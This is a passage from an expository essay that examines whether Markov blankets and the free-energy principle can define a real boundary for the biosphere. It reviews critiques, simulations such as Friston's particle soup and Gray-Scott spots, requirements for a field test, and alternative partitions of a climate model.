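Another limitation is that the theory relates free energy to the average flow, the average rate at which a variable changes for a given value of the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues point out that this can differ from the rate at which the most likely value changes.

In the river example with *c* = 1, the most likely level of the marsh is half that of the river. When the river is one unit above normal, the marsh is on average still rising, at 0.5 units per unit of time. But a river that high is on average falling at one unit per unit of time, so the most likely level of the marsh is falling at 0.5. Aguilera and colleagues give a similar example with two variables, in which the system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it. In their simulations with six variables, a path that followed the average flow soon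 drifted away from the real one, even when the noise was very small.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who defend the theory, discuss the ambiguity behind this objection in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). They welcome the critique but dispute its treatment of surprise and free energy. Friston and colleagues had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of the same stimulus, which reveals a pattern that no single response shows clearly.

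For the biosphere, the comparison works for some changes in sunlight but not for others. The eleven-year solar cycle repeats, so a long enough record would contain many occasions on which the planet had nearly the same temperature and air, and a researcher could average over them. The Sun's long-term brightening, by about 1% every 100 million years, happens only once. There is one Earth, and each level of brightness comes with its own continents, oceans and organisms. Averaging therefore can't show that the biosphere has inferred the brightening, although this is the change that the Gaia hypothesis most needs to explain.

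### Blankets over histories

In the river example, the river's state at a single moment is not a Markov blanket between the marsh and the pond, but its whole history screens them off from each other. Someone with a complete record of the river could calculate how much water it had sent to each, so the only remaining uncertainty would come from their separate disturbances. These are independent, so a full marsh would no longer be a reason to expect a full pond.

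The result about histories in the first section follows from the same reasoning. Because the four noise terms are independent at each instant and the forbidden influences are absent, the joint probability of the outside and inside histories, given the starting states and the full history of the blanket, is a factor for the outside times a factor for the inside. This holds even if the functions in the equations change over time, as long as the same influences stay absent, so the result can apply when the Sun is brightening.

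The split between sensory and active states is essential here. If a single blanket variable responded to both internal and external states, conditioning on its history would make them statistically dependent, just as drought and beetle attacks can become correlated when we look only at dead trees.

| Arrangement | Blanket at one moment | Blanket over histories |
|---|---|---|
| The river drives the marsh and pond, and neither affects it | No | Yes |
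| The marsh and pond affect the river as strongly as it affects them | Yes | No |
| Marsh, first channel, second channel and pond in a chain, with equal influence both ways at each link | Yes | Yes |

In the thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa treats the blanket over histories as the proper definition and notes that statistical physicists already had the same idea, which they called multipartite processes. Da Costa also sets out the sparse coupling conjecture, that in sufficiently large and nonlinear systems a blanket over histories implies a blanket at each moment. The conjecture came from simulations. Da Costa cites only partial demonstrations of it, but says it always holds for one class of systems with smoothly varying noise. Heins and Da Costa verify the conjecture for linear systems of the kind they study, but warn that it could fail in nonlinear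 ones if the circulation between two variables depends on a third.

Defining the blanket over histories makes its existence easier to prove, but applying the definition to the biosphere would be harder because it would take a continuous record of temperature and greenhouse gases from a starting date, as well as the state of the forests and soils on that date. A blanket over histories also doesn't by itself show that the biosphere infers anything. As the first section explained, the version of the theory that works with histories leaves the specific flow of internal and active states undetermined.

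### Organisms that change the variables

Both versions assume a fixed list of variables. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that living systems don't have one. They support enaction, which explains minds through an organism's history of interaction with its world. On this view, an organism can change how it is coupled to its surroundings, which may alter the relevant variables, the constraints on them and the laws they follow. In a steady state, by contrast, the probabilities of the system's states never change. Di Paolo and colleagues don't claim to prove that the two can't be reconciled, and they allow that the theory's proponents might find a way.

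Their argument is about organisms and minds, but the biosphere's history contains an even clearer case. For roughly the first half of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Microbes that split water with sunlight released it as waste, and it began to accumulate about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen made new ways of living possible, removed methane from the air and gave rise to the ozone layer, which filters sunlight. An analyst who had listed the climate's variables 3 billion years ago would have had no reason to include oxygen or ozone.

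A defender of the theory could add oxygen and ozone to the blanket. Oxygen could be an active state because organisms change it directly, and ozone could be a sensory state because sunlight makes it from oxygen. The new partition might satisfy the four equations as well as the old one did. But the theory alone doesn't determine this partition, because someone has to know about the new metabolism first.

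The defender could also include every possible gas and metabolism from the beginning, with most of them at zero. The steady state then becomes the problem. If the probabilities never change, an Earth without oxygen must be as likely now as it was 3 billion years ago, and the planet would have to lose and regain its oxygen repeatedly. But Earth has kept some oxygen in its air for over 2 billion years. This problem doesn't arise in the 2026 model because its equations and parameters stay fixed during each run.

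A blanket over histories doesn't require oxygen to appear and disappear repeatedly, but it does require that internal and external states never influence each other directly as life evolves. Photosynthesis breaks this condition if sunlight is external and metabolism internal, and so do the earlier forms that produced no oxygen, since they also used light directly. An analyst could use a different partition for each era, but would then have to explain why the resulting blankets are all boundaries of the same biosphere.

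Di Paolo and colleagues also object to treating a Markov blanket as the boundary of an autopoietic system, as Friston did for organisms. Autopoiesis requires a network of processes that regenerates itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings. The stirred coffee has a steady state, and a pendulum on a beam has a Markov blanket, but neither makes its own parts. Di Paolo and colleagues say that Friston supported the connection only with a broad analogy. The same objection applies to Rubin and colleagues' claim of planetary autopoiesis.

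## Searching for Markov blankets in simulated and observed data

Aguilera and colleagues showed that even simple linear systems can lack a Markov blanket, so researchers have to check whether a particular system has one. They need data on the inside, the outside and the boundary, and must test whether the inside and outside are still related once the boundary is known. Very few studies have done this, and the simulation study that first extended the theory to living things in general did not.

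### Friston's soup of particles

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles to support his claim that something like life is almost inevitable wherever things interact over short distances. Each particle moves and has three chemical quantities that vary chaotically. Particles within one unit of distance affect each other's chemistry. They repel each other strongly at close range, attract each other when their chemistry is in step, and drift towards a common centre. After about 1,000 seconds of simulated time, they usually settle into a jostling cluster.

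To find a blanket, Friston recorded which particles had come within range of each other at least once in the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. This gives a table *A* of direct influences, with a 1 where one particle can affect another and a 0 elsewhere. From it he calculated

$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A$$

The three terms identify a particle's children, its parents and its children's other parents, as in Pearl's definition. Friston took the eight most densely interconnected particles as the internal states and used *B* to find their blanket. The analysis leaves 82 particles outside, so the blanket must contain 38. He called a blanket particle sensory if outside particles influence it and active if they don't. The active particles lay beneath the sensory ones, which reminded him of a cell's skeleton supporting its surface.

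This procedure finds sparse coupling, a pattern of missing links that *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) calls the local Markov condition and distinguishes from conditional independence, the global one. To test whether the inside and the outside were related, Friston used the chemistry of the eight internal particles to predict the movement of each external particle. Five of the predictions were better than any in a control where he ran the external movements backwards in time. He put the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 2,000.

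The result shows that internal and external states are related, which they would be with either a perfect or a leaky blanket. To test the blanket, Friston would have had to add the states of the 38 blanket particles to the prediction and see whether the internal states still improved it. The predictions also used internal activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement, so they are not forecasts. Friston asks whether the internal states predict external events or cause them.

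He also stopped some particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. The cluster fell apart whether he did this to the internal, the sensory or the active particles. This is good evidence that the interactions hold the cluster together, but they could also do that with a leaky blanket.

### Labels that can move

Friston remarked in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Critics later cited flames as an objection to the theory, since organisms also replace their material. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead respond in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* with an algorithm that allows the matter that makes up a blanket to change over time.

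The algorithm describes a system with three groups of summary variables, one each for an object, its boundary and its environment. At each moment, a label assigns each measured element, such as one point on a fuse, to one of the three. Labels can change over time, but an element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from the environment to the object. The algorithm estimates the summary variables from the current labels, updates the labels to fit those variables, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. They need some such preference because, as they point out, every element has a blanket at every moment.

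| System | Division with the best score or found most often | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass a swing along the row | The moving balls are the object, and balls join the boundary briefly when they collide | In another common solution, the still balls are the boundary between the two ends |
| A flame travelling along a fuse | The burning zone is the object, with a boundary at its front and back | Some runs made the burned part of the fuse the object, with lower scores |
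| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles chaotically in either of two loops | The point is the object in one loop, the environment in the other and the boundary in between | The object and environment never exist at the same time |
| A simulated cell made of particles | Five objects, including early and late forms of the membrane and nucleus | Eight particles keep changing labels |

Beck and Ramstead say that the algorithm answers several criticisms: that blankets can't describe things with moving boundaries or changing material, that the theory requires a steady state, and that a system has too many blankets for any of them to define an object. The burning fuse does answer the first criticism, because the boundary moves with the flame while the fuse stays in place. This would be useful in ecology, where a forest can spread uphill and animals can leave a lake and return.

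However, the algorithm cannot show that a system lacks a blanket. Its equations fix the direct influences between object and environment at zero, so every run assumes a blanket, and the score only ranks the resulting descriptions. Testing for a blanket would require comparing the best run with a model that allows direct influences. The two solutions for Newton's cradle also show that quite different divisions can fit the same motion.

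Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the present version of their method can't be relied on for prediction, partly because it treats nonlinear effects as noise. It also needs a lot of data. They trained it on 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time, whereas ecologists can't observe 200 replicates of the same forest.

### Chemical spots that divide

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) tests whether patterns in the Gray–Scott model have a Markov blanket. The model describes two chemicals, U and V, that spread and react on a flat surface. A steady supply of U arrives everywhere, while V converts U into more V and also decays. With suitable settings, V gathers into spots that use up the U around them, grow, split in two, compete and die. These spots are good candidates for a blanket because they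 are compact, persist by exchanging material with their surroundings, and interact only with what is next to them.

Pearson simulated the chemicals on a grid of about a million points, where a typical spot has a radius of about 21 points. For each spot, he took the average concentration of V in its core as the inside, and the average in a ring 24 points wide just beyond its edge as the outside. Averaging can only lose information, so if the two averages remain related once the blanket is known, the full inside and outside must be related at least as strongly.

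Pearson's main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the spot's edge. He also tried the concentrations of the two chemicals at the edge, and then in a band of the surrounding field.

Two of Friston's supporting conditions held only partly. The edge of a spot moves slowly, by about 3% of its radius between snapshots. The flux changes more slowly than the inside, but no more slowly than the outside. U flowed in and V flowed out in all of roughly 96,000 observations, which fits the idea of separate incoming and outgoing channels. Pearson gives this little weight because he defined a spot as a place with a lot of V, and V would naturally diffuse out of it.

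### Why flux makes the dependence stronger

The inside and outside of a spot have a correlation of −0.24, which weakens to −0.19 once the flux is known. The squared correlation is the share of variation the two sides have in common, and knowing the flux reduces it by about 38%. Three further sets of runs, 2,500 runs in all, gave reductions of 38–40%. The remaining correlation is about the size of the leak in the three-variable example in the first section.

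Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The inside and outside share 0.075 nats when nothing is known about the boundary. This rises by 73% to 0.130 nats once the flux is known, and falls by 19% to 0.061 nats once the concentrations at the edge are known. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of −0.24 would share only 0.03 nats, so a linear test misses more than half of the dependence here.

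Flux increases the dependence because it is an effect of both sides. V diffuses out at a rate that depends on the difference between its inside and outside concentrations. If the difference is 2 and the inside concentration is 5, the outside concentration must be 3, even if the two were unrelated before the flux was measured. Statisticians call such a shared effect a collider. The dead tree that links drought to beetles in the first section is another example.

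Some of the 38% reduction in the linear test may also be misleading. Holding the difference fixed makes the two concentrations rise and fall together. This positive relationship would partly cancel the original negative correlation, and the result would look like screening.

Pearson checked whether crowding, spot size or age, or field-wide fluctuations could explain the leak, and none did. Comparing each spot only with its own history gave a correlation of −0.26. A different way of identifying spots gave correlations from −0.07 to −0.26, depending on how it treated spots that touched, but conditioning on flux still raised the mutual information overall, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. In a small group of touching spots that he had to separate by computer, however, conditioning on flux removed most of a weak dependence.

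### A thick band screens anything

Next, Pearson measured how much of the surrounding field an observer must know for the inside of a spot to be independent of everything farther out. He repeated this for disks of the same size in areas without spots. The table gives the dependence, in nats, that remains once the flux and the average concentrations in the band are known. Slightly negative values are estimation noise.

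| Width of the band (grid points) | Empty disks | Spots |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

A band about as wide as a spot's radius makes the dependence negligible. Some of the drop probably comes from distance alone, because the outside region moves farther away as the band widens. This result is compatible with both the critics' finding that a thin partition is not generally a blanket and the reply from Ramstead and colleagues that approximate blankets become nearly certain as sparsely coupled systems grow.

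But the band doesn't distinguish the spots from the empty disks, which needed an even thinner one. The screening therefore comes from diffusion, which connects each place only to its neighbours. The same would hold on land for anything that spreads only between neighbouring places. A wide enough strip around any square kilometre of countryside would screen off its interior, even if the square were half forest and half car park.

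The band is also large compared with the spot it encloses. A disk with a radius of 21 points has an area of about 1,400 points, and a band 24 points wide around it adds about 5,000, for a total of about 6,400. Pearson's snapshots contain about 190 spots each, or one per 5,400 points. The bands must therefore overlap, and a spot's blanket includes parts of its neighbours or of their blankets. Blankets like these could not divide a landscape into separate ecosystems.

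Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots by fitting a simple statistical model that treats the outside as the hidden cause of the flux. The free energy rises as a spot approaches division and drops sharply when it divides, as one might hope for a lifelike system. A much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, follows almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93 across 689 divisions. Pearson concludes that finding this pattern in the free energy is not evidence of inference, since one can calculate a free energy whether or not the system infers anything.

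Pearson's study is a single-author preprint that covers one setting of one model. He used the language model Claude extensively to write the code and run the analyses, though he has published the code. Friston's equations assume ongoing random noise, which the simulated chemistry lacks, and the test covers only blankets at one moment. A blanket over histories would be easier to find, because in equations like these the concentrations inside any fixed closed curve depend only on their starting values and on the full record of concentrations along the curve. But this is true even of a curve drawn around empty space.

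### What the geological record can show

Rubin and colleagues' main observational evidence for their planetary blanket is the geological record. They cite a review that puts the Earth's surface temperature between 0 and 40 °C for the last 4 billion years, and ancient zircon crystals that suggest there was liquid water 4.4 billion years ago. The temperature range cannot have held throughout, because the Earth was covered in ice at least twice, and its average temperature would then have been below 0 °C. Still, the record shows that conditions suitable for life have lasted for a very long time and returned after large disturbances.

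*The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* contrasts regulation and luck as possible explanations for persistence. Rubin and colleagues write that a lifeless Earth with today's atmosphere would have had frozen oceans until about a billion years ago. This implies that the early atmosphere was different, but it doesn't show that life caused the difference.

Persistence is not evidence of screening. In the three-variable example from the first section, the perfect and the leaky blanket have the same average and the same spread for every variable. They differ only in how strongly the outside and the inside correlate, so someone with a complete record of the blanket variable alone could not tell which case it came from. The temperature record has the same limitation, because temperature is a sensory state, and therefore part of the blanket, in the partition that Rubin and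 colleagues use. They took that partition from the equations of their climate model, and testing it against the Earth would require matching records of biomass, carbon dioxide and absorbed sunlight.

They also cite statistical studies that, by their account, show the climate staying near a steady state over geological time and behaving like a control system. Such results concern regulation, which does not by itself establish a Markov blanket. A thermostat can return a house to its set temperature even when draughts connect its rooms to the street.

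### What a field test would need

A limited search found no study that tests for a Markov blanket in field data from an ecosystem. Pearson, who studies simulated chemistry, knows of no earlier direct test even in simulated systems of interacting, self-replicating structures. A field test is possible in principle, but most ecological data would not be enough to do it.

Ecologists would have to choose the variables and the boundary before looking at the results, then measure the inside, the boundary and the outside at the same times. For the lake in the second section, that means recording the refuse at the landfill as well as the algae and the inlet. Lake researchers would otherwise have little reason to record the refuse.

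The choice of boundary measurements would also matter. Many forests have towers that record the net flow of carbon dioxide and water vapour between the trees and the air. These flows depend on both the forest and the air above it, as the flux does in Pearson's spots, so conditioning on them could create a dependence that wasn't there. Temperature, humidity and gas concentrations at the edge would be safer choices for a blanket, together with enough of their past values to account for slow responses in soil and wood.

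Measurement error can also make a perfect blanket look leaky. Take the perfect blanket from the three-variable example, and suppose that an instrument's readings correlate at only 0.9 with the true blanket variable. The outside and inside then correlate with the readings at 0.72 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, and their partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.72 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.72^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} \approx 0.12$$

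instead of zero. Ecologists would need repeated readings to estimate the error and correct for it.

They would also have to decide in advance how large a leak to accept. Pearson accepts a dependence below 0.01 nats as approximate screening, which for normally distributed variables is a partial correlation of about 0.14. Detecting a leak of that size with 80% probability takes about 400 independent observations. At one reading a year, a single lake would need 400 years to supply them, but 40 similar lakes could do so in ten years if each year were independent of the last. Because differences in depth and climate between lakes can produce correlations that exist in no single lake, the analysis would have to compare each lake with its own average, as Pearson did with his spots.

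The most informative addition would be a control like Pearson's empty disks. Ecologists could run the same analysis on plots of equal size placed at random across the landscape. If the forest's edge screened its interior better than the edges of the random plots screened theirs, that would be evidence that the blanket belongs to the forest. If the random plots' edges did equally well, the result would show only that most influences travel short distances.

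There are no similar planets to compare with Earth, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the biosphere's internal states. Lucht, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Unresolved*, say that well-founded measures of how well the biosphere is functioning are "still lacking or rudimentary". A simulated Earth would avoid the measurement problem, because the computer records every variable. But Lucht and colleagues also say that current Earth system models do not substantially address how ecosystems function. A blanket found in one of these models would therefore mostly reflect the model's physics and chemistry.

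## Whether the boundary is found or chosen

If a forest's edge passed such a field test, ecologists would know that one set of measurements screens another set from the rest, but not whether they had discovered where the forest ends or only found a convenient way to simplify its statistics. Philosophers and theorists have argued over this question since about 2020, mostly using brains and organisms as examples. The Earth is a useful test case because Rubin and his co-authors have partitioned it twice, giving the planet's albedo a different role each time.

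### A tool mistaken for an edge

Bruineberg and colleagues introduced the names Pearl blanket and Friston blanket because they thought other writers had confused a tool for inference with a real boundary. They point out that a model of the Sun isn't hot, and compare the tool to a map and the boundary to the territory.

Much of the critics' evidence consists of quotations. In 2018, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that the boundary of a system "can be described as" a Markov blanket. This is a weak claim, since a coastline can also be described as a curve. On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which treats the blanket as the boundary itself rather than a description of it.

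Bruineberg and colleagues argue that treating a Markov blanket as a real boundary is reification, which means treating something abstract as if it were concrete. They conclude that anyone who wants Markov blankets to show where organisms end faces a dilemma. Pearl's concept is sound, but nothing about organisms follows from it. Adding the premise that some blankets are real edges would give the desired conclusion, but the conclusion would then depend on that premise, which needs its own defence. They list the 2020 application to the Earth's climate among the ambitious uses of the formalism.

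A dispute about the mind supports the view that the boundary is chosen. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue that perception and thought happen entirely inside a boundary, and that the mind has to infer everything outside it. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark used them to defend the view that minds extend into the body and its surroundings, because a living thing has more than one blanket and its blankets can change. If the mathematics located the edge of the mind, it could hardly support both arguments.

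### The hammer and the knee

Their clearest example is the reflex a doctor tests by tapping a patient's knee. In one of Pearl's diagrams, the doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, and the patient's intention leads to a command from the brain. The blow and the command both affect neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it.

If the brain's command in a knee-jerk reflex is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child. A blanket includes a child's other parents, so the hammer blow becomes part of the patient's boundary. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket includes a stranger's kick. The statistics are correct in both cases. For example, inferring the brain's command from the activity of the spinal neurons requires knowing whether a hammer has struck, even though nobody thinks the hammer is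 part of the patient.

Friston's 2013 rule would classify the hammer blow as a sensory state because something external causes it, but the blow would still be part of the blanket. A blanket needn't coincide with the skin, but one that includes the blow no longer marks where the patient ends.

The answer also depends on how much detail the diagram includes. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, and the muscle sends a signal to the spinal cord. Once these steps are in the diagram, the muscle's signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. A modeller could always add another step closer to the neurons, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that there is a final step.

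The blanket also depends on which variables a researcher chooses as internal. In their network of eighteen hidden variables, choosing variable 10 gives a different blanket from choosing variable 9. Friston made a similar choice when he looked for eight internal particles in his simulated soup. Bruineberg and colleagues add that he based the links between particles only on their chemical interactions and gave no reason for leaving out the forces that push and pull them. Particles also influence each other through those forces, so including them could have produced a different blanket.

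"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" accepts some uses of the formalism. A neuroscientist who estimates a hidden process in the brain from a magnetic signal is making an inference with a model, and a Markov blanket reduces the calculation she has to do. In his simulation of a primordial soup, Friston instead treated one part of the model as an agent and asked whether it infers the rest, which the paper calls inference within a model. The paper says this could be an interesting demonstration in an idealised world, but that it can't support claims about what real systems are.

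### A blanket that is there from the start

Raja and colleagues made a related complaint in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). In their view, the free-energy principle is a modelling method that exploits one fact: if a system's steady state has a Markov blanket, a theorist can describe the system as inferring the causes of what it senses. The inference therefore comes with the blanket. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, agrees with them about this and restates their main argument as follows:

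1. If the principle describes a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some interesting systems have no Markov blanket.
3. The principle therefore does not describe those systems.

Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its second premise. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a sparsely coupled system approaches 1 as the system grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they may leak, but the blanket index, which measures how far a system is from perfect screening, tends to zero with size. On this account a small leak no longer disqualifies a system, and Ramstead thinks that even a candle flame, whose material changes constantly, may qualify. Da Costa's later thesis still calls the underlying claim a conjecture.

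If the proof does cover ecosystems, a large forest almost certainly has a nearly perfect blanket, but so do the northern half of the forest and the forest together with the nearest town. The reply defends the scope of the principle well, but the more systems the theorem covers, the less useful a blanket is for determining where any one of them ends. Like the earlier argument from locality, the reply also does little to support a model of the Earth with four variables.

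Raja and colleagues also said that the free energy principle is only one formalism among several, and named the maximum entropy principle as an alternative. Under this rule from physics, one chooses probabilities that fit what is known and assume nothing more. For example, someone who knows only the average and the spread of a lake's level would use a bell curve. Ramstead answers that the two principles are two views of the same thing, because a model of what a system "believes" about its surroundings can always be converted into a maximum entropy model of the whole, which is the best possible model given what the modeller knows.

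This is a good answer to the charge that the free-energy principle is arbitrary, but it also makes the model depend on the modeller's knowledge. The best model for a researcher who has measured temperature and carbon dioxide may not be the best for one who has also measured clouds, and the two models may not contain the same blanket.

### Boundaries that organisms rebuild

A steam engine keeps the same cylinder walls from one year to the next, but an organism continually destroys and rebuilds its parts, including its boundary, and dies if the rebuilding stops. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that, because of this, it matters less than it seems whether stable Markov blankets are real or exist only in models. In her view, organisms don't have stable blankets, and neither does any model that captures what organisms need in order to exist.

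Material turnover doesn't rule out a Markov blanket, because a pattern can last while its material changes. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, for instance, follows a flame along a fuse even as new material keeps entering the boundary. But tracking a boundary doesn't explain how a system makes one. The equations of active inference don't explain this either, because they start with the sensory and active states already in place.

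In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) treat Markov blankets as derived modelling tools. They say that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions, so having one isn't enough to identify which of these systems produce their own boundaries. To find that out, a researcher has to ask whether the system regenerates the organisation it needs to keep existing.

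The Earth does better than a pendulum by this standard. Plants on land take up roughly a seventh of the carbon dioxide in the air each year, and respiration and decay return nearly as much, so living things keep removing and replacing part of what Rubin and colleagues call the boundary. Rubin and colleagues justify their partition in a similar way, saying that the biosphere has produced and modified the atmosphere over geological time. These processes are the best argument for a real planetary boundary, but the blanket mathematics doesn't represent them. The equations leave out the yearly exchange, and the other half of the boundary is temperature, which organisms can influence but can't build.

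### Whether one boundary is too much to ask

Ramstead's other reply, *The empire strikes back* (2021), argues that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are one concept in two mathematical settings, static statistical inference and systems that change over time under random disturbance. He seems right on this narrow point, because in both settings the inside and the outside are independent once the blanket is known. Bruineberg and colleagues themselves say that a Friston blanket is close to a Pearl blanket as long as it is treated as part of the scientist's model, not of the world. The two sides disagree mostly about how much other authors have claimed on the basis of these blankets.

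The article by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues drew 35 commentaries, but the disagreement continued. In their reply, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), they still began by asking whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets. They then asked what commitments about reality the concept brings and what it can explain.

One of those commentaries accepts that Markov blankets yield no single boundary between an agent and its environment, but argues that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to yield one. On this view, needing extra assumptions doesn't make the result arbitrary or merely instrumental. This is a strong reply. Newton's laws don't predict an orbit until an astronomer supplies the masses and positions of the planets, yet the planets are real. A bee and its hive might both be agents with different boundaries, and the three partitions of the invented lake could likewise suit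 three different ecologists.

But the astronomer can defend her extra assumptions with evidence. She can calculate Jupiter's mass from the motion of its moons, and anyone can check the result. A researcher who draws a Markov blanket around a forest needs comparable evidence for the choice of variables, and so far the main evidence for any choice has been that the variables fit the four roles.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) argues that the contrast between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries is too sharp. A researcher can start with a blanket as a tool and then add details of the actual boundary, such as how a cell makes its membrane. The result is still a model, but it describes mechanisms more specifically.

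Seth and colleagues also distinguish being a model from having one. A Watt governor has spinning weights that close a steam engine's valve when the engine runs too fast. An observer can describe the governor as being a model of its environment, although it contains no separate model that it uses. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them is better described as having a model. They say that claiming a system has a model is warranted if the claim leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The 2026 simulation doesn't yet meet that standard, because ordinary heat loss and a thermometer reading predict its main results at least as well.

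### Whether usefulness is enough

An instrumentalist holds that a blanket needs no justification beyond its usefulness. *The empire strikes back* recommends this reading and criticises Bruineberg and colleagues for giving it too little attention. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) goes further, arguing that describing things as estimators of their surroundings doesn't confuse the map with the territory, and that the accusation is itself a fallacy. It presents the free-energy principle as a map of any map that a physical system could hold. It also concedes that reification remains possible in principle, so the defence doesn't extend to every application of the free-energy principle.

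Instrumentalism works well for many purposes. A physiologist who models the body's temperature can treat the skin as a fixed boundary and ignore the cells it sheds, because they hardly affect its temperature. Instrumentalism works less well for a general theory of life, which must also explain how the boundary is rebuilt.

An instrumentalist also can't conclude that the Earth is an agent because it is useful to describe it as one, just as describing a thermostat as wanting the house warm doesn't give it wishes. Rubin and colleagues say that their formulation "enables us to interpret" the Earth system as showing a possible elementary form of agency, which an instrumentalist could accept. But they also say that the climate's steady state "entails active inference operating at global level", which is a claim about the planet itself.

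### Albedo in two roles

The two partitions of the Earth put the same physical quantity in different places.

| | 2020 partition | 2026 partition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Metabolic rates | Biomass |
| Sensory | Temperature | Temperature |
| Active | Greenhouse effect and albedo | Carbon dioxide |
| External | Sunlight at the surface | Sunlight left after reflection, which includes the effect of albedo |
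| Direct influence on albedo that the roles rule out | Sunlight | Life |

The change matters because each role rules out an effect that occurs in nature. If albedo is an active state, algae can raise it by brightening clouds, but sunlight can't directly lower it by melting snow. If albedo is part of the external state, it can change as ice responds to sunlight and warmth, but a forest spreading over snowy ground can't directly lower it.

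Each of the four roles (external, sensory, active and internal) excludes direct effects from either external or internal states, so a quantity that sunlight and life both change directly fits none of them. The albedo of the real Earth, taken as a single number, is such a quantity.

Rubin and colleagues say that the tracking in their simulation seems to validate their identification of the active and sensory states and supports the earlier proposal. But the tracking can't support the role that proposal gave albedo, because the simulation gives albedo a different one. One passage in their article also describes albedo and the solar constant as parameters of the active boundary states, although the equations put both in the external state.

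The external state was also partly an addition. Nielsen's climate model has only three independent variables, and none is left to serve as the external state. Rubin and colleagues added delay and noise to radiation, as a "mathematical expediency", because the theory requires independent variables on the two sides of the blanket. This is a reasonable modelling step, but it means they made an external variable to give the equations the right form, rather than finding one already in the climate model with a blanket around the rest. If the delay and noise shrank to zero, temperature would completely determine radiation, and the biosphere would have nothing external to infer beyond what the blanket already contained.

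### Counting the partitions

Once a modeller has settled on the variables, there is much less freedom than this might suggest. Four variables can take four different roles in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The 2026 equations contain six direct influences between different variables:

- Radiation and carbon dioxide each affect temperature.
- Temperature affects radiation, biomass and carbon dioxide.
- Biomass affects carbon dioxide.

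Temperature affects everything else, so it can't be internal or external and must be part of the blanket. If it is the sensory state, the internal state must not affect it, so only biomass can be internal. Biomass affects carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide can't be external and must be the active state. That leaves radiation as the external state, which gives the published partition.

If temperature is the active state, biomass has to be external, because the external state must not affect the active state. Carbon dioxide can't be internal, because biomass affects it. It therefore becomes the sensory state, and radiation becomes internal.

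Only these two of the 24 assignments work, and they are mirror images of each other. When the absorbed sunlight is the agent, it senses carbon dioxide, acts by warming the planet, and infers the biomass. Ramstead suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked", since a person's heartbeat is inside the body but external to the brain that monitors it. This removes some confusion, but it fits both assignments equally well. Choosing the biosphere as the agent requires a reason beyond the pattern of influences, such as the fact that organisms are alive.

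A different list of variables gives another valid partition of nearly the same planet. In this version, the Sun's brightness varies and is the external state. Albedo is a separate variable that follows temperature after a short delay as ice spreads and melts. Temperature depends on the Sun, albedo and carbon dioxide, while biomass still depends on temperature and affects carbon dioxide. With albedo and carbon dioxide as active states, none of the forbidden influences is present. This partition is close to the 2020 one and uses the same physics as the 2026 one.

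A researcher can use the 2020 roles to ask whether life tracks the Sun, and the 2026 roles to ask whether life tracks the sunlight that the planet keeps. The simulation holds the Sun constant within each run, so it cannot test whether life tracks the Sun.

### Letting life change the albedo

In Daisyworld, living things change the albedo themselves, whereas in the 2026 model only ice does. To see what the daisies would do to the partition, let each unit of biomass raise the share of sunlight that the planet absorbs by *c*. The radiation equation becomes

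$$\dot R = \gamma\left[g(T) + \tfrac{S_0}{4}\,c\,M - R\right] + \omega_R, \qquad \frac{\partial \dot R}{\partial M} = \gamma\,\tfrac{S_0}{4}\,c$$

Sparse coupling requires that the external state's rate of change not depend on the internal state, so the derivative on the right must be zero, which happens only if *c* is zero. Dark vegetation makes *c* positive and pale vegetation makes it negative, so the partition fails in both cases.

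None of the 24 assignments works after this change. Temperature still has to be part of the blanket, and biomass still has to be internal or external. But biomass now directly affects both radiation and carbon dioxide, so neither can be on the opposite side of the blanket from biomass.

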